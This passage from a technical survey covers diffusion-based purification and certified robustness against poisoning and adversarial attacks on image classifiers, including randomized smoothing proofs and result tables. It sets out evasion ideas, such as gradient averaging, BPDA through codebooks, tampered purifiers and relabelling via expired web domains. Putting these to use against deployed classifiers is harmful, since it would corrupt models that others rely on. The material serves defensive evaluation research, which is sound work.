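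AntiPure's goal would suit someone who wants to make images useless for training. Damaged texture alone will not make a classifier label one particular otter as a dog, so a targeted poisoner needs the perturbation to survive cleaning in a specific form. Yang and colleagues rejected that option, but their reason is not conclusive. Although a single random output is hard to control, an attacker can average gradients over many outputs, as evaders did successfully against DiffPure. The poisoner would also have to predict how a classifier that has not yet been trained will respond to what survives.

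### Tampering with the purifier

The purifier is a trained model, so an attacker may be able to poison it too. This worked against DataElixir with a patch trigger and, less well, against PureGen's energy-based model, but in both cases the purifier had trained on the same pattern it later had to remove.

In tests by Bhat and colleagues, training the energy-based model on Narcissus patterns did not help the attack when the patterns differed in size. Attacks at 16/255 succeeded 5.35% of the time when the model had been trained on patterns of size 8/255, compared with 8.73% when it had been trained on clean images. Zhou and colleagues found that their tampered diffusion model, which had failed to remove its own patch trigger, did not add that trigger to other data. After they used the model to clean four datasets poisoned with different triggers, the patch worked at most 0.71% of the time.

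Bhat and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to reach both the purifier's training data and the classifier's. PureVQ-GAN, however, uses the same dataset for both. Branch and colleagues argue that the purifier can still learn what natural images look like from the 99% that are clean, and their results at 1% poisoning support this. The argument weakens as the poisoned share grows, and they did not test shares above 1%.

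If images have reliable timestamps, a developer could train the purifier only on those that are probably older than the attack. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* notes that timestamps are often available, and proposes describing an attack by how far in advance it started and how long it lasted.

The publisher of a public diffusion model controls its whole training process, like the dishonest contractor in BadNets. A malicious publisher could try to train a model that cleans most images properly but preserves one trigger, or that adds a trigger to clean images. Experiments with poisoned training data do not measure this threat. An attacker who can only tamper with part of the training data can still do damage, as Beerens and colleagues showed.

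### False labels and real photographs

PureGen, PureVQ-GAN and ECLIPSE change pixels but keep the original labels. An attacker who can add the otter photograph to the training set with the label "dog" does not need to perturb it, and after cleaning it will still be an otter labelled "dog".

Poisoners often cannot choose the labels, but they can sometimes control them indirectly when the data comes from the web. A developer may use the captions in an image index as labels, and an attacker who buys an expired web address in the index can replace the picture, which makes the old caption a false label. Wang, Hu and colleagues note that people can easily detect wrong labels, but a developer cannot have people check hundreds of millions of images.

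DataElixir corrects labels, but only after identifying the attacker's target class from the images it flags. Zhou and colleagues tested it with as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 500 images, all with triggers. A few mislabelled images without triggers might not make any class stand out.

An attacker can also choose which real photographs to use. Sleeper Agent, an earlier backdoor attack that shares some authors with Guided Diffusion Poisoning, starts from photographs with unusually large loss gradients, which make much more effective poisons than random ones. The attacker still perturbs them, so this is evidence that selection strengthens a poison, but not that unaltered photographs would be enough.

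### Which defences faced an informed attacker

PureGen, DataElixir and ECLIPSE each tested attackers who knew something about the defence, but gave them different abilities. The table leaves out the tests with tampered purifiers.

| Defence | What the informed attacker did | Result | Not covered by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PureGen | Made Narcissus patterns using gradients through an energy-based model | Almost no loss of protection | Gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope |
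| DataElixir | Put triggered test images through the same cleaning | Success between 3.12% and 4.46% | Triggers designed to survive cleaning |
| ECLIPSE | Made unlearnable noise on a network with the purifier's structure | 82.62% accuracy, against 25.93% with no defence | Gradients through the trained purifier |
| PureVQ-GAN | No such test | – | – |

PureGen's test is the most direct. Bhat and colleagues computed gradients through the Langevin steps in three ways while making the Narcissus patterns. They report that this produced more effective poisons than the usual procedure, presumably against undefended classifiers, so the gradients were probably informative. They think attackers who poison training data do not typically know the defence.

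The gradients could still be wrong, because differentiating through a Langevin step requires second derivatives, and earlier attack software left out similar ones for GDMP. An independent test that checked the gradients and included other poisons would strengthen the case for PureGen.

The attacker in DataElixir's test assumed that cleaning leaves a trace of the trigger in the training images, and that the classifier might learn this trace. The attacker tried to reproduce the trace by cleaning triggered test images in the same way. This succeeded more often than the ordinary attack, which had succeeded between 0.58% and 1.31% of the time with the same five triggers. The increase could come from a weak backdoor or from cleaned images being harder to classify. The attacker changed only the test images. Zhou and colleagues did not test poisons designed to keep the attacker's label throughout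 cleaning, which would target the way DataElixir finds poisoned images.

For ECLIPSE, Wang, Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the structure of the diffusion model and the greyscale and noise steps that follow it. The attacker turns the diffusion model's network design into a classifier U and solves

min over θ of E[ min over δ of L(U(C(x + δ); θ), y) ],

where C applies the greyscale and noise steps. This is error-minimising noise made on a different network, with part of the defence included.

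A ResNet-18 trained on the cleaned images was 82.62% accurate, compared with 82.72% against REM, an attack that wasn't designed for ECLIPSE, so the attacker gained very little from knowing the defence. On the new poisons, adversarial training reached 82.76% and JPEG compression 80.98%. ECLIPSE may be robust, but the attack also left out the most useful information, which is what the diffusion model had learned. The classifier U had the same structure as that model but was never trained to remove noise. An attacker could instead train a diffusion model on similar images and compute gradients through it.

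Branch and colleagues say that attackers "cannot bypass" PureVQ-GAN's codebook, but they did not test an attacker who tried. Choosing the nearest codebook entry gives no useful gradient, but a poisoner could try to get around that with BPDA. The codebook might still have too few entries for a working poison to survive, but the published results do not show whether this is true.

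## Denoising and generative classifiers with a proof of robustness

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper bound on the true value, whereas a certified defence gives a lower bound. For each test image, it computes a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted label. Certified accuracy at a given distance is the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a guarantee reaching at least that far.

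### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a method that works with networks of any size. It starts from an ordinary classifier f and builds a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when random noise covers the image:

g(x) = arg max over c of P( f(x + noise) = c ).

The noise is a separate draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for every colour value. Let pA be the probability of the commonest label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

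R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ = 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and f gives the most common label 90% of the time and the runner-up 10% of the time. Then R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. An attacker who shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, more than five times as long. A change of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image would shift each value by about 1.5/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would require f to mislabel fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion.

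The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap. The f that loses the most votes has a flat boundary between the classes, at right angles to δ. With that f, the commonest label keeps a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹ and turns a point on the curve back into a probability. In the example, this falls to exactly one half when δ has length 0.32. No other classifier with the same pA can do worse. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

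The defender cannot compute pA exactly for a neural network and must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on its probability. They set pB to one minus that bound, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The method abstains if the bound is below one half. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

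The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ.

Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images, since an ordinary classifier does badly on them. On ImageNet, they certified 49% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures.

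### A diffusion model as the denoiser

An earlier method, denoised smoothing, avoids retraining the classifier by removing the noise before classification. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a public diffusion model as the denoiser and an existing classifier:

1. Find the diffusion time t at which the model's noise matches σ, which means σ² = (1 − α(t)) / α(t).
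2. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √α(t), so that it looks like one of the model's own training inputs.
3. Run the diffusion model once and take its best estimate of the finished picture.
4. Classify that estimate.
5. Repeat with new noise, count the labels and compute the radius.

On the diffusion model's colour scale of −1 to 1, a σ of 0.25 becomes 0.5, so α(t) must be 0.8. This noise level is about one and a half times the one DiffPure used against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

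DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps, whereas this method takes one. A single step gives a blurry picture, but the usual random sampler adds fresh noise at every step and may add detail that belongs to another class. Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers did better on the blurry pictures than on the random sampler's. A deterministic sampler did better still, raising a wide residual network's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

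Diffusion models also denoise better than networks trained for one noise level. At σ = 0.5, a vision transformer correctly labelled 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by a diffusion model trained on the full range.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ℓ2 radius. Each entry is the best of three noise levels.

| Classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
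|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method at each radius | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Vision transformer, unchanged | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| WRN-28-10, fine-tuned, CIFAR-10 images only | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

The transformer had been pretrained on a much larger collection of images. The last row shows that the method doesn't depend on this pretraining, provided that the classifier has some training on denoised images.

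For ImageNet, separate rows for each noise level show the trade-off better.

| Noise | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier method at each radius | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

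The zeros come from the sampling limit. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 copies per ImageNet picture, so the largest radius they could certify is about 0.8 at σ = 0.25 and 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Their method is clearly better at small radii, but by their own figures an earlier ensemble method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2, although they describe their results as the best up to a radius of 2. With more noise, the diffusion model increasingly fills in content from the wrong class.

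### Why the proof survives adaptive attacks

Better attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robustness, but the theorem of Cohen and colleagues doesn't involve an attack. It holds for "any deterministic or random function" f, so f can include a diffusion model that an attacker knows completely and can steer. A poor or easily manipulated denoiser lowers pA and shrinks the certified radius but does not make the certificate false.

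The theorem also explains how DiffPure could fail. DiffPure adds noise too, so the same formula limits how much an attacker can change the outcome of a majority vote. The limit depends on the length of the attacker's change divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a full 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 image, DiffPure's ratio is about ten, while a certificate based on 100,000 copies can't cover a ratio above 3.8. Changes this large were therefore far outside the range where a proof was available, and DiffPure's robustness to them depended on how the denoiser and classifier happened to behave.

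The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the result of a single random cleaning. Even inside the certified radius, an attacker can still look for an image on which the vote is nearly tied. The smoothed classifier would then often abstain, which may itself be harmful if a person or another system has to take over.

A classifier can also certify an ordinary mistake, because a certificate only guarantees that nearby images get the same label. Researchers can count the answers that are both certified and correct because their test images have labels, but the images a deployed classifier receives usually don't.

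### Improvements since 2022

In *DiffSmooth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) clean the image with a diffusion model and then smooth the classifier's predictions again around the cleaned image. They report 53.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 and give the previous record as 36.0%, although Carlini and colleagues had reported 38.1%.

A different weakness is that denoised images differ from the ones the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

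x̂ = x + σ · (noise − estimated noise),

so any error in the diffusion model's estimate remains in the picture. They use a search like PGD to find noise that makes this error as confusing as possible, then train the classifier on the results. The perturbation here is in the noise, not in the photograph. They report new records for certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) certify the robustness of a guided denoising process with many steps. They treat each step as a noisy release of information about the input and use differential privacy to add up how much is released. One form of guidance improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

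In the ImageNet table, no single noise level σ is best at every radius. But a defender can't simply choose σ separately for each image, because an attacker might change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to label the image. Each has a certified radius, and the final label is certified to the smaller of the two. The chances of error in the two steps add up, so the method splits the usual allowed chance of error between them.

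This adds about 60% to the computation needed for a prediction. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image.

The newest work tries to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) estimates the effect of the noise using a linear approximation of the network around the image. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

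### Certifying against poisoned training data

The function f can be a classifier that takes a photograph, but it can also be a whole procedure that takes a training set, trains a classifier and returns its label for one test image. Rosenfeld (2020) describes an early version of this approach, for attackers who change training labels, in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. The defender trains many classifiers, each on randomly flipped labels, and takes a vote among them. The vote can withstand more changed labels when the winning margin is larger.

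Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, apply the idea to perturbed training images. They add noise to every training image, denoise each one in a single step and train a classifier on the results. They repeat this with new noise and take a vote among the classifiers. The certificate guarantees that the poisons do not alter the vote on an unmodified test image, provided the total change to the training data is small enough.

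That total is very restrictive. Hong and colleagues define the distance between two training sets as the sum of the ℓ2 lengths of the changes to all their images. If an attacker alters 500 images by 8/255, each change can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, for a total of 870. If the changes are treated as a single vector instead, its length is still about 39.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers. With a 0.1% error allowance, this limits the radius they can certify to about 3.2σ, or 3.2 at their strongest noise level of σ = 1.0. By their definition, this radius covers one image with every pixel altered by 8/255, not 500 such images. They compare the certificate with real attacks using the figure for a single image, 1.74, which makes the certificate look closer to practical attacks than it is.

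Training took 15 seconds per classifier on an A100 graphics processor, or 1.7 days in total. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

### How the certificate treats the randomness of training

Two training runs on the same images usually give different classifiers, because the starting weights and the order of the batches are random. The theorem allows f to be random, so pA is the probability of a label over both the noise in the images and the randomness of training. The defender must draw both afresh for every run, and the guarantee applies only to the vote over runs, not to a single classifier trained on data that was cleaned once.

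The theorem also requires the training images to reach the classifier only through their noisy versions. One of Hong and colleagues' ways of recovering accuracy violates this requirement, because it trains for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images before switching to the denoised ones. The weights at the switch depend directly on the poisons, so the proof no longer applies, although Hong and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because it does not depend on how the classifier is trained. Starting from a network pretrained on separate data doesn't cause this problem.

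The same condition applies to any other choice that depends on the data. For example, if a developer chooses the learning rate by looking at the original images, an attacker could influence that choice too.

### Results against seven poisoning attacks

Hong and colleagues also tested the defence in practice, without a certificate. The attackers knew the victim's network and could change up to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. The first five attacks target a fine-tuned network, and the last two a network trained from scratch.

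| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, σ = 0.1 | Success, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy: none / 0.1 / 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 68.8% | 0% | 0% | 93.6 / 93.3 / 92.7% |
| Convex Polytope | 12.2% | 0% | 0% | 93.7 / 93.3 / 92.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93.5 / 93.3 / 92.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 1% | 0% | 0% | 93.2 / 93.3 / 92.6% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 7% | 0% | 0% | 93.4 / 93.3 / 92.6% |
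| Witches' Brew | 65% | 9% | 3% | 92.3 / 86.5 / 71.9% |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor | 35% | 17% | 8% | 92.4 / 86.1 / 73.0% |

The paper's summary gives backdoor success rates of 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. This is fair for fine-tuning, but training from scratch on the denoised images lowered accuracy by about six points at σ = 0.1 and about 20 at σ = 0.25. Two of the three backdoors hardly worked even without the denoising. The certificate doesn't cover any of them, because the attacker also adds a trigger to the test image.

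Light cleaning did worse when the attackers had an ℓ2 limit instead. At σ = 0.1, Witches' Brew still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time at that noise level.

The study also compared the method with adversarial training, which reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew to 2% but lowered clean accuracy to 66.5% and left the success rate of Bullseye Polytope at 96%. The FRIENDS noise defence did about as well as denoising against Witches' Brew, with 8% attack success and 87.6% clean accuracy.

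Denoising therefore stops many attacks far larger than the certificate covers. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because current attacks are weak or the certificate is too conservative, and both may be true. As in most tests of training-data cleaning, the attackers did not design their poisons to survive denoising.

### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model that takes a class as input can classify images without a separate network. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the procedure. The program adds noise to the image, runs the model once for each possible class and measures how well the model estimates the noise. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the class with the lowest average error:

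ŷ = arg min over y of E ‖ ε_θ(x(t), t, y) − noise ‖².

A picture of a frog should be easier to denoise when the model has the label "frog" than when it has the label "truck", so the classifier picks the label with the lowest denoising error. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem. If all classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one that makes the image most likely, and the denoising error for each class approximates how unlikely the image is for that class.

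*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built such a classifier from Stable Diffusion and fine-tuned it on attacked images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 82.81% accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. This would be well above the RobustBench record of 75.28%, even though that record is for a smaller budget. The paper's ℓ2 accuracy of 86.05% is also for a budget of 0.05, only a tenth of the usual one.

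The ℓ∞ figure needs the same caution as DiffPure's original AutoAttack results, because this classifier also relies on random noise and many runs of a large network.

*Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) offers firmer evidence by proving that a diffusion classifier's output can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. If one class leads by enough, no perturbation within a certain radius can change the prediction. This bound is loose because it uses the same maximum rate everywhere. The paper certifies larger radii by adapting the classifier to noisy images and applying randomised smoothing. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy above 80% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and above 70% at 0.5, compared with 79.3% and 65.5% for the best classifier of Carlini and colleagues.

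The computation needed to classify an image grows with the number of classes. If the program tests 1,000 noisy versions per class, it runs the network 10,000 times for one CIFAR-10 image and a million times for one ImageNet image. Smoothing multiplies this by the number of copies in the vote. Huang and colleagues note that this much computation makes it impractical even to evaluate diffusion classifiers fully on ImageNet.

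### Small radii and changes that people cannot see

Each certificate from smoothing requires running the network many times. At the 825 images per second that Carlini and colleagues report, 100,000 copies of one CIFAR-10 image take about two minutes, and the whole test set would take two weeks on one graphics processor. *LipNeXt* (2026) cites both this computing time and the small chance of a false certificate as drawbacks, and describes the latter as unacceptable where security is critical. It uses networks designed to limit how quickly their output can change as the input changes, so the guarantee is exact and needs no random copies.

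Adversarial training still gives higher measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, Wang et al.'s classifier for ℓ2 attacks kept 84.86% accuracy at a budget of about 0.5, while the best certified accuracy here is a little above 70% at that budget. A developer who needs a guarantee may accept the lower accuracy, but one who mainly expects known attacks probably would not.

The certified ℓ2 radii are small compared with the usual ℓ∞ budgets. On ImageNet, shifting every colour value by 4/255 changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker could shift 1,000 of the 150,528 colour values by about 8/255 each.

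Kassis and colleagues point out that some changes too faint for people to notice are larger than the certified radius. For example, moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel hardly alters how it looks, but it can change thousands of colour values and produce a large ℓ2 distance, which a certificate for a radius of 0.5 does not cover.
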